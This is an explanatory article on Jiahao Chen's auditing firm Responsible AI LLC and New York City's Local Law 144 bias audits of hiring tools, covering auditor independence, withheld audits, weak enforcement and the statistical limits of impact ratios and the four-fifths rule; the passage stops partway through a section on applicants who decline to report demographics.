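# Jiahao Chen's Responsible AI LLC and the limits of independent bias audits

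## Jiahao Chen, his firm and New York City's bias audit law

Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC, or Responsible AI LLC, is a one-person firm in New York that audits AI systems and advises on building them. Jiahao Chen, a machine learning researcher who had spent more than four years at two large banks, founded it in 2022, while the city was drafting rules for a new law on hiring software. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The law was likely to create work for auditors like Chen, but he warned the city in comments in October 2022 and January 2023 that the audits it was about to require could miss a good deal.

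### From MIT to the banks

Chen graduated in 2009 and stayed in academia because, as he recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Young Professionals Briefing* in about March 2024, it was a bad year to look for a job in industry. At MIT he was a research scientist and co-founded the Julia Lab, which worked on scientific uses of the Julia programming language. He left for Capital One in 2017. *Jiahao Chen*, a profile on the networking site Peerlist, lists him at JPMorgan Chase from March 2019 to October 2021. He was a director of AI research at the bank and a founding member of the department.

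Chen's first models at Capital One disappointed him. They ran on logistic regression and naïve Bayes, decades-old statistical methods he had taught at MIT, and he felt he had fallen for "a bait and switch", according to SCAI's *CHEN Jiahao* (2023), a speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI. The bank used these methods because of banking regulation. A lender must be able to explain a model's behaviour to people and must show, before using the model, that it does not discriminate. Logistic regression makes explanation manageable because it adds up weighted inputs, so a reviewer can read off which ones counted against an applicant, whereas a large neural network provides no such list.

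Chen's work focused on that constraint. He started a responsible machine learning group at Capital One, and at JPMorgan he worked on new techniques for fair lending review and for model risk management, the banking practice of checking a model for errors and misuse before and during its use. He left the banks assuming that someone must test a model before it makes decisions about people, and that a regulator must back the test. Hiring software had developed with much less testing and regulatory oversight. Employment discrimination law applied to it, but no rule required vendors to prove anything before a sale.

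Chen went from JPMorgan to Parity Technologies, a startup that audited AI systems, where he was co-founder and chief technology officer. He developed risk management methods there for employment decision systems and signed a first sustaining customer within six months, according to SCAI. In a public comment dated 24 October 2022, he wrote of Parity in the past tense and signed as owner of Responsible AI LLC, which he called a company "offering algorithmic auditing and consultancy services". The comment is one of twenty on *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), a page where the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) collected responses to its first draft of the rules for Local Law 144. The department also enforces the law.

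### What the firm offers

A copy of the firm's web page *About Responsible Artificial Intelligence LLC* gives the founding date as September 2022. That date is consistent with Chen's comment to the DCWP, though he also wrote there that makers of hiring software and a law firm had been asking him about compliance since the start of that year. The site lists the firm's fields as finance, employment, education and healthcare.

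The firm offers consulting and auditing. As a consultant, Chen works with a client's data scientists to turn vague policies and changing regulations into requirements that engineers can build to, try out designs, and measure the trade-offs between goals. As an auditor, he offers to certify that a system complies with current or coming rules, to find risks and help remedy them, and to testify as an expert witness. In New York, a consultant who had helped design a hiring tool could not then audit it, because the DCWP's first draft already defined an independent auditor as someone not involved in using or developing the tool.

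On Chen's site, the firm defines responsible systems as those that "take into account the needs of multiple stakeholders". Those needs often conflict, so the work involves managing several objectives at once for as long as the system runs. The term "responsible AI" is usually used more loosely, as an umbrella for fairness, privacy, security, explainability and other properties that a developer can check off before release.

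An employer who wants a fair hiring tool may strip names from résumés to hide applicants' sex and race from the software. Chen pointed out at the Council on Foreign Relations that this is not enough, because a women's college or a women's lacrosse team on the résumé can reveal the same information, and a model may pick up patterns too faint for any person to notice. Testing whether the tool favours men also requires knowing which applicants were women, which is information the employer removed to make the tool fair. Parity likewise wrote in its comment to the DCWP that vendors avoid collecting demographic data in order to comply with privacy laws, and then cannot produce the figures for an audit. A checklist that lists privacy and fairness separately does not show that meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

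The definition has a drawback for an auditor, because balancing needs against one another does not produce a pass or a fail. It also leaves open who decides the balance when one of the stakeholders is paying for the audit.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in the autumn of 2021 and made employers responsible for audits and notice, as the Washington nonprofit CDT (2022) explained in its comments on the draft rules. These duties also apply to employment agencies but not to software vendors, even though most employers buy their tools. This split explains much of the demand for outside auditors. Chen expected few employers to have the expertise to judge a tool themselves. He warned that an auditor would need the employer's hiring records and the vendor's code and training data, and that the contract between the two might not allow access.

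The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). An AEDT is software, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that gives a simple output such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. A typical example is a program that ranks résumés for a recruiter. The DCWP read "substantially" narrowly. Under its rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that, under the first draft of the rules, an employer could use two tools and weight them equally, and neither would be covered. The first draft did cover outputs used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the DCWP removed "modify"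 in the second draft, and the research institute Data & Society (2023) objected.

An employer may use a tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The statute defines the audit as an impartial evaluation that at least tests for disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. In practice, the auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability. The employer then posts a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool.

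Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, though the rules do not oblige the employer to provide another process. Some employers objected to the waiting period. NYU Langone Health told the DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in its 2022 fiscal year, and that a ten-day delay would prolong staff shortages. Those figures also help explain why a large employer wants software to sort its applicants.

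A first violation costs an employer up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day the employer uses a tool without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

The arithmetic at the centre of the audit is short. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its candidates whom the tool or the employer moves forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group:

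impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 120 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 100 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 37.5 ÷ 50, or 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that US regulators use in employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look closer. Advancing three more women would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 takes the ratio from federal practice but sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary laws against discrimination. In October 2022, Chen urged the city not to write any threshold into the rules.

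The rules took longer than the city had planned. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, and the DCWP published its first draft of the rules in September 2022. Schmidt and Hendrick (2022), in *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool*, noted that the DCWP then postponed enforcement to 15 April 2023 because so many people had commented. It published a second draft in December, and Chen responded to it on 23 January 2023. The final rules came out in April. Sherer and Yantis (2023), in *As July 5th Rapidly Approaches*, described a roundtable in late May at which the DCWP was still explaining to employers which tools the law covered. After a further delay, enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

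### Audits on record

No published Local Law 144 audit is known to name Responsible AI LLC. This is limited evidence that the firm has done none, because employers post their summaries on their own websites rather than in a city register, and the rules do not require a summary to name the auditor, although the New York Civil Liberties Union had asked for this. Chen may also have done work that clients kept private. Responsible AI LLC's *About Jiahao*, an undated biography on the copy of his site, says his clients include unnamed sovereign wealth funds, startups, nonprofits and government agencies. It also lists organisations that have sought his expertise, a phrase that could cover a paid audit or an invited talk.

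Beamery, a London recruiting software company on that list, announced on 1 November 2022 that an outside auditor, Parity, had finished testing its AI for bias. Beamery (2022) quotes Parity's chief executive, Liz O'Sullivan, but does not mention Chen, who had left Parity by then. He may have worked on the audit before he left, but no source credits him with it.

O'Sullivan described the audit's method in Computer Weekly's *Parity AI talks about auditing recruitment algorithms for bias*. Parity first asked whether machine learning suited the task at all. It interviewed people who built, used or were affected by the system, partly to learn how recruiters responded to its recommendations. The auditors then tested each input for unexpected correlations with protected groups, checked whether the training data were balanced and whether the company had a reasonable definition of a good match, and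 followed the system through to its predictions about real candidates. O'Sullivan said the audit went this far because averages over very large numbers can hide harm to small groups.

All of this goes well beyond a table of impact ratios, but it is the auditor's own account of its work, presented with a satisfied client. Beamery offered its customers a summary. Neither the announcement nor the interview includes a selection rate or an impact ratio, so outsiders can learn from them how Parity conducted the audit but very little about what it found.

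### The city post

In mid-January 2024 Chen joined the city government as director of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Office of Technology and Innovation. The city had advertised the post a year earlier but did not announce his appointment. His name first appeared in a press release about two months later, as City & State reported in *The Adams administration quietly hired its first AI czar. Who is he?* He was to carry out the AI Action Plan, a list of 37 measures for the city's own use of AI, and advise agencies on using it responsibly. The job did not put him in charge of Local Law 144, which remained the DCWP's responsibility.

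He gave his reasons at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he spoke for himself and not for the city. ChatGPT had spread within sixteen months, faster than government was used to, and he worried that policymakers felt they had to act without knowing what to do. He had worked on AI risk for years and saw a chance to "put my money where my mouth is". Two months into the job, he was struck by how seldom agencies build their own tools. They buy them from vendors who rarely let anyone look inside, so they have to rely on assurances and contract terms. He had described employers to the DCWP as being in much the same position.

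It is unclear whether he still holds the post. No dated source after the spring of 2024 places him there, and none reports that he left. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) records work on 35 of the 37 measures but names no staff. The office has since gained a new head, Lisa Gelobter, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026) covers the new appointments but does not mention Chen. An undated business directory, Neuron's *New York City Office of Technology & Innovation*, still lists him as director, but such directories are often out of date. The last dated source to present Chen as the firm's owner is the Singapore profile of December 2023, and there is no public information on whether the firm has taken on any work since he joined the city.

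## Who counts as an independent auditor

Local Law 144 calls for an audit by an independent auditor, but the DCWP had to define who qualifies. Its September 2022 draft first defined an independent auditor as a person or group responsible for the audit and "not involved in using or developing an AEDT."

Mike Fetzer, who gave no affiliation in his comments to the DCWP, noticed that the draft rules could let a company audit itself. The draft did not require the auditor to be a separate legal entity. In one of its examples, a vendor carries out a bias audit at an employer's request, using data from the vendor's customers. In another, an employer audits the "culture fit" scores of its own applicants. Since most vendors build the tools they sell, Fetzer concluded that a vendor's employees could audit its tool as long as those employees had not developed it.

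The DCWP replaced the definition in its December 2022 draft. The version it adopted in April 2023 appears in the DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An independent auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues within the scope" of the audit. An auditor does not qualify if it:

- "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing the AEDT";
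- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer that uses or wants to use the tool;
- has, at any point during the audit, "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in the vendor or such an employer.

The DCWP also rewrote the example that had troubled Fetzer so that the vendor now gives its data to an independent auditor. The notice's list of changes made between December and April includes none to the definition of an auditor.

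In *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce called the December definition of an independent auditor "overly restrictive" and asked for the September wording back. It argued that outside auditors had no universal standards or certification, so nobody could guarantee that their measurements were valid. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data practices, raised the same concern and asked the city to set professional standards for auditors. The DCWP neither restored the September wording nor set standards. It keeps no list of approved auditors, and the law does not require auditors to be approved.

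The ban on auditing a tool one has worked on has no time limit. In June 2023 guidance, the DCWP wrote that it applies to people "regardless of where they work currently". The other two bans apply only during the audit, so someone who left the vendor last week and never worked on the tool could audit it today.

### Paying the auditor

In his October 2022 comment, Chen described an "unavoidable conflict of interest" when companies pay for audits of their own products, because an auditor who wants more work has a reason to keep the client happy. He wrote that some companies, which he did not name, had heavily censored audits before releasing them, and that others had used academic publication to gain the approval of peer reviewers. He also noted that financial auditing had struggled with the same conflict for decades.

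In his second comment, Chen (2023) pointed out that under the December draft, an auditor who takes a fee and hopes for another next year arguably has a financial interest in the client. If the city enforced that reading, he wrote, "there would be no business opportunity for for-profit algorithmic auditors". He asked the DCWP to say how "financial interest" applied to audit fees and to standing agreements for future audits.

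The adopted rules do not define "financial interest". The city evidently did not mean to bar ordinary fees, since its guidance lets a vendor arrange an independent audit of its own tool. The city also briefed the audit industry on the law in May 2023, as the DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) records. The wording also supports this reading, since an interest "in" an employer suggests shares more readily than a fee. It is less clear whether a five-year retainer would count, or reliance on one client for half of an auditor's income.

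Chen's two comments are compatible. Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a conflict of interest, which a loose definition of independence leaves in place, but a strict definition puts them out of business. Chen asked for limits on audit contracts and for government checks on the audits, but he did not propose that anyone else choose or pay the auditor.

### What a contract can control

Chen warned in January 2023 that an auditor could meet every part of the definition and still be unable to produce an objective audit. The contract might limit which tests the auditor could run or report, or require the client's approval before publication so that the client could first weigh the damage to its reputation. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers from disclosure, might cover part or all of the audit. A client that controlled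 the report could also commission tests beyond the legal minimum, publish the flattering results and suppress the rest. Chen called this "ethics-washing by hiring auditors that are independent in name only", where ethics-washing means using an audit or a statement of principles to look responsible without a serious examination.

The rules require an employer that uses a covered tool to post the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios, whatever its contract with the auditor says. The contract matters most for any other findings. For example, an auditor might produce the required tables for a résumé-ranking program and also compare applicants by age, which the law does not require. If the tables look fine but the age comparison looks bad, a client whose contract lets it approve what is published can post the tables alone and still comply with the publication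 rule. Readers of the summary would not learn that the auditor had found a problem.

The required figures also leave room for choice. According to the DCWP's guidance, the law does not specify which historical data an audit must use. An employer can limit the data to one region or period, though the audit should explain why. Cen and Alur observed in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In practice, a client can settle many of those questions in the contract before the auditor starts.

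An auditor who has promised not to publish a judgment can still form an honest one, and the DCWP's guidance does not mention contract terms. The definition's opening test, that an auditor be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment," could still be read to exclude anyone bound by such a contract, which would answer much of Chen's complaint.

Chen's position on privilege is less clear than his position on the other controls. In October 2022 he wrote that compliance audits usually happen under privilege, and he was sympathetic to the reason, which is that clients can then fix what the auditor finds without incriminating themselves. Three months later he wrote that privilege would undermine the transparency the audits were supposed to bring.

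Both statements can be true if a company commissions a private audit, repairs the tool, and then has an independent auditor test the repaired version for publication, which would benefit applicants. But privilege equally protects a company that reads the private audit, repairs nothing and looks for a more favourable set of data. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) still suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits, to find and fix gaps before the city finds them.

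### Design help and audits from one firm

The definition is awkward for a firm like Responsible AI LLC, which sells both design advice and audits. A large consultancy might at least try to assign the two kinds of work to different people, but a one-person firm can't.

The hardest case for such a firm arises when a vendor follows its advice. Suppose Chen audits a tool and finds that one question in it screens out women, and the vendor removes the question on his advice. When the tool needs a new audit a year later, Chen has arguably been "involved in developing" it. The rules do not define where advice ends and development begins. On a cautious reading, an auditor who helps fix a tool loses the yearly audits they could have kept by only reporting the numbers.

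The ban on past involvement covers only the tool under audit, so it does not exclude an auditor who advised the same vendor on a different product. Whether that auditor is independent again depends on whether a consulting fee counts as a financial interest.

Auditors have reasons to offer such advice. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues sent 42 invitations to people working with the law and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. They found that the law gives auditors only one job, producing a report. An auditor who wants to reduce discrimination has to do so through other services, such as consulting or advice on model design. The interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor, and the researchers distinguished four auditor roles, each with different services. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part,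 so the sample may not reflect the whole field.

### Who took part in the rulemaking

Chen was also commenting on rules for the kind of work he was paid to do. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, complained in her October 2022 comment that vendors, employers and "commercial entities wishing to conduct AEDT audits" had dominated the discussion, and that job candidates and employees were conspicuously missing. Chen's first comment appeared on the same page later the same day.

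Groves and colleagues classified the next round of comments, the 46 that the DCWP received in January 2023, and their count partly supports her. Seven came from system developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from employment platforms, against 13 from civil society organisations, some of which employed members of the research team. Few labour groups took part. At least one of the law firms that commented, Sanford Heisler Sharp, represents workers and wanted a broader law, so the count does not divide neatly into business and the public.

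Chen had an obvious interest in asking the city to confirm that audit fees were acceptable. His other requests are harder to attribute to self-interest. Limits on contracts would drive away clients who wanted control of the results, though they would also protect a strict auditor from cheaper and more compliant rivals. Parity, his former company, told the DCWP that it refused to audit tools it considered pseudo-scientific. A vendor that Parity turned away could try another auditor, since the city does not approve auditors. A commenter who gave his name only as Chris said in the DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) that AI auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests, and that auditors might favour large clients unless they too had rules to follow.

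### Audits that employers kept to themselves

The first large search for audits posted under the law suggests that clients control what the public sees. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

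The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the city's narrow definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

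The published audits were strikingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors in the interview study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short of that mark. Several described clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the auditors' accounts make this the most likely explanation for at least part of the pattern. The accounts also fit Chen's warning about suppressed tests, except that here the client suppressed the whole audit.

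An employer may have a financial reason to do this, because a discrimination suit can cost far more than the fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A posted ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in such a suit, and at the time of the study no federal body had promised to protect employers who published such a ratio to comply with a local law.

Even posted audits can be hard to find. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, leaving the earlier results unavailable to anyone who had not saved a copy.

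### Who checks the audits

In October 2022, Chen proposed that the city invest in its own auditors and regulators, who would assess whether the private audits needed auditing. He drew the idea from finance, where government examiners check work that companies have paid for.

The city already had a modest version of this, which the New York State Comptroller evaluated in a December 2025 report on the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt reported in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of these concerned the bias auditor's independence. Their employer, DCI, sells audits under the law and stands to gain from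 stricter enforcement.

The comparison supports Chen's view that reviewing paid audits a second time turns up problems. It also shows that giving the job to a city agency is not enough. DLA Piper wrote that the DCWP had a formal workbook for these reviews but did not use it. The DCWP also did not consult the Office of Technology and Innovation, where Chen took his city post, when deciding whether a company had broken the rules. Chen, who had worked on auditing hiring tools, was a city employee for at least part of the period, but no source suggests that the DCWP consulted him.

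The 17 were potential violations, and the DCWP declined to investigate them all fully, so it is unclear how many would hold up. The 32 companies were also a favourable group, because their names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had tracked employers that posted audits. Choosing companies this way misses audits that clients paid for and withheld.

The DCWP relies mainly on complaints, and it receives few. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report a problem with a hiring tool, 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP. The agency asks complainants to name the tool, which applicants who received no notice may not be able to do. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the DCWP invites reports of missing audits, summaries and notices, but does not mention auditors who lack independence. Applicants would struggle to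 detect such an auditor because the evidence would be in a private contract.

Sources disagree on whether the DCWP could do more under the present law. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the DCWP rarely attempts it. The DCWP cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, review audits more thoroughly and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

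These changes affect how the DCWP enforces the law but don't alter the definition of an independent auditor. In August 2026, the DCWP's page still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guidance, neither of which defines "financial interest" or specifies what an audit contract may forbid.

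## What a ratio of selection rates can show

An auditor with no ties to a client can still publish a misleading figure. In January 2023, Chen gave an example from the city's draft rules, which included a sample audit of a résumé-screening tool. The tool in the sample selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Chen wrote that a "statistically naive auditor" might report this as falling below the usual 0.8 mark, even though 17 people are arguably too few for the ratio to be reliable.

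### Seven of seventeen

The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, a rate of 41.2%. White men had the highest rate in the table, 52.2% (215 of 412), so the women's ratio is 41.2 divided by 52.2, or 0.789. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.68.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For 7 of 17, the Wilson method, a standard formula suited to small samples, gives roughly 22% to 64%. If white men's rate stays fixed at 52.2%, the women's ratio could be from 0.41 to 1.23. The tool could therefore be selecting these women less than half as often as white men, or more often than white men.

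In the same table, the row for Black men illustrates Chen's point better than the one he chose. Their ratio is 0.806, just above the 0.8 threshold. The p-value below is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | p-value against white men |
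|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 | – | – |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.806 | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.014 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.789 | 0.41 to 1.23 | 0.37 |

A reader who relied on the 0.8 mark would look into the women's result and overlook the Black men's, although the evidence of a real difference is much stronger for Black men. That evidence is not conclusive, because the table compares 13 groups with white men, and a low p-value is more likely to occur by chance in 13 comparisons than in one.

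The DCWP's table also contains a mistake. It lists 408 Hispanic applicants with 204 selected, for a ratio of 0.97, but the breakdown by sex has only 395 with 172 selected, which would give a ratio of 0.84. The mistake appeared in the DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* in December 2022, and the DCWP repeated it in the adopted rules.

### Disparate impact as law, finding and metric

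Chen had been writing about the 0.8 mark before the city drafted its rules. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, a technical report from Parity, argued that computer scientists had taken one small part of discrimination law and given it the name of the whole. They separated three things that people call "disparate impact":

- a body of US discrimination law;
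- a finding by a court or regulator that someone has broken that law;
- a metric in software, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's.

A ratio of selection rates cannot by itself establish a legal finding of disparate impact, because a disparate impact case has several stages and the ratio bears on only part of the first. Raghavan and Kim describe three stages in employment cases in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024). The plaintiffs must first show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

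The first stage alone involves choices that no formula can settle. Watkins and colleagues imagine a case about women firefighters in Brooklyn. The women could be compared with the population of Brooklyn, where they serve, or with that of all New York City, where the department recruits. Courts have rejected claims because the comparison population was too broad. The practice must also have caused the gap. The impact ratio of 0.789 in the city's sample would not establish which population to use, whether the practice caused the gap, or whether the tool measures anything the job requires.

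The metric that Watkins and colleagues criticise comes from a 2015 computer science paper by Michael Feldman and others. A data set has disparate impact, in that paper's definition, if

Pr(YES | minority group) ÷ Pr(YES | majority group) ≤ 0.8

where Pr(YES | group) is the share of the group that gets the favourable outcome. The federal four-fifths rule divides by the rate of the *most selected* group, while this formula divides by the rate of the *majority*. The two agree only when the majority also does best.

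The city's rules contain a second sample audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the two methods give opposite results. White applicants, the largest racial group, have the lowest rate at 37.5%, and Hispanic applicants have the highest at 64.2%. Dividing by the highest rate gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58, Asian applicants 0.65 and Black applicants 0.78. Dividing by the white rate, as the majority formula does, puts every other group above 1, so a program using that formula would report no disparate impact.

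Either version also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. Fred Oswald, who studies workforce testing at Rice University, gave the DCWP an example in which a tool selects 1.5% of one group and 2% of another. The ratio of selection rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, but the rejection rates are nearly identical at 98.5% and 98%. In his opposite example, the tool selects 76% of one group and 95% of the other. The ratio is exactly 0.8, which passes, but the tool rejects 24% of the first group and only 5% of the second, a rate almost five times as high.

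Watkins and colleagues make the same general point but get the algebra wrong. They give the ratio of rejections as the reciprocal of the ratio of selections. For Oswald's first example, that would be 1.33, but the correct figure is about 1.005. Their conclusion that the two ratios differ still holds.

### The metric in software

Watkins and colleagues also looked at seven software toolkits for measuring bias in a model. Six suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring-test company pymetrics, wrongly described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Aequitas also applied the threshold to other measures, such as the false positive rate. FairPlay, a commercial product, used it for mortgages, although federal fair lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule in this context.

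The paper cites at least 600,000 downloads of the toolkits by February 2022 as a sign of how far the error could spread. However, about 390,000 of those were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, which the paper praises for its care and which was the only toolkit that suggested no threshold. The others had about 284,000 downloads, not counting three commercial products with no public figures. Leaving out the threshold did not always prevent the error, since the researchers found a data scientist who saw none in Fairlearn and used the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit instead.

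A revised version, *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024), appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in June 2024. It lists Chen at Responsible AI LLC, although he had joined the city government that January. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that the value in the 2015 paper was chosen for "notational convenience only" and that the 2015 paper's influence on the toolkits is hard to prove. They had no data on how the toolkits affected the people models assess. They worry that a company could present a ratio above 0.8 as proof of compliance and skip the costlier work of finding out why groups fare differently.

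### Where the 80% came from

Chen told the city in October 2022 that the threshold was "effectively set arbitrarily" at a 1971 meeting of California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. His later paper supports this only in part. Watkins and Chen trace the earliest mention of the rule to California guidance of 1972 and found no official explanation of the number. Their source for the compromise is a 2006 handbook by Dan Biddle, and they call the evidence anecdotal. They don't date the meeting, though 1971 would fit with guidance issued a year later.

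The same account makes the rule sound less arbitrary than Chen did. The drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the commission's staff could not run one, so they adopted a ratio that anyone could calculate, though the exact number was a compromise. If a ratio passed, no significance test would be needed.

Federal agencies adopted the rule for similar reasons. It appeared in a 1974 memo and then in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, when the head of the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. The guidelines generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, though a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and Chen's 7 of 17 fits that exception almost exactly.

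Chen's claim about the courts is better supported. Raghavan and Kim found that a ratio below 0.8 is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a finding of disparate impact. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the four-fifths rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, and several federal appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive. In 2021 a federal court in Iowa held that satisfying the rule was not enough to defeat a claim when other statistical tests showed a disparity.

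### What the city kept

Most of this criticism does not apply directly to Local Law 144. The law's rules divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, as the federal guidelines do, so the objection to using the majority does not apply. The rules also call the result an "impact ratio", not "disparate impact", and set no pass mark.

The DCWP said its calculations were consistent with the section of the federal guidelines that contains the four-fifths rule. It adopted that section's method of dividing selection rates but not its exceptions for small or statistically insignificant differences. Readers who know the 0.8 threshold will apply it anyway, and the employer that took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 may have feared this.

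Dividing by the highest rate also has a weakness, because that rate may belong to a tiny group. In the culture-fit sample, the 16 Hispanic men and the 4 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the top rate of 75%. If all four men in the smaller group had scored above the median, instead of three, the top rate would have been 100%, and the Hispanic men's ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 without any change in their own scores.

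### Ratios and significance tests

Chen asked the city to accept several valid metrics and to "insist on tests of statistical validity". Such tests address a gap in the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but at the smaller firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the result.

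Yet both firms might pass a significance test. In a standard two-sided test, even the larger firm's gap has a p-value of about 0.10, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. A company could therefore hire a third fewer women than men, from equal numbers of applicants, and have no significant disparity to report. Such tests favour employers with little data, because a small sample rarely produces a significant result, however unfair the tool may be.

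In very large samples, by contrast, even very small differences can be statistically significant. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 49% of women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the p-value is about 0.65. With 100,000 of each, it is below 0.00001, although the ratio is 0.98 in both cases and few people would call the gap serious. Some New York employers do work on this scale. NYU Langone had 368,536 applications in one year. Some courts therefore also consider *practical significance*, meaning whether the gap is large enough to matter.

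Statistical tests also require judgment. In a 2016 case against San Francisco, two experts used different standard methods. One used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other used a chi-square test and found one. A ratio is easier to check because a job applicant can calculate it from the counts without choosing a test.

A ratio published with a confidence interval would show both the size of a gap and how uncertain it is. The city did not require intervals or p-values. Its rules allow test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", but the DCWP's guidance doesn't define that standard. The December draft of the rules only required the published summary to give rates and ratios. The adopted rules also require the number of applicants in each group, so a reader who knows some statistics can calculate the interval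 if the auditor leaves it out.

### People who do not answer

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows each applicant's sex and race. In practice applicants volunteer this information, and Chen warned that those who refuse are not a random sample. People are more likely to withhold an answer when belonging to a group carries stigma or could expose them to harm.

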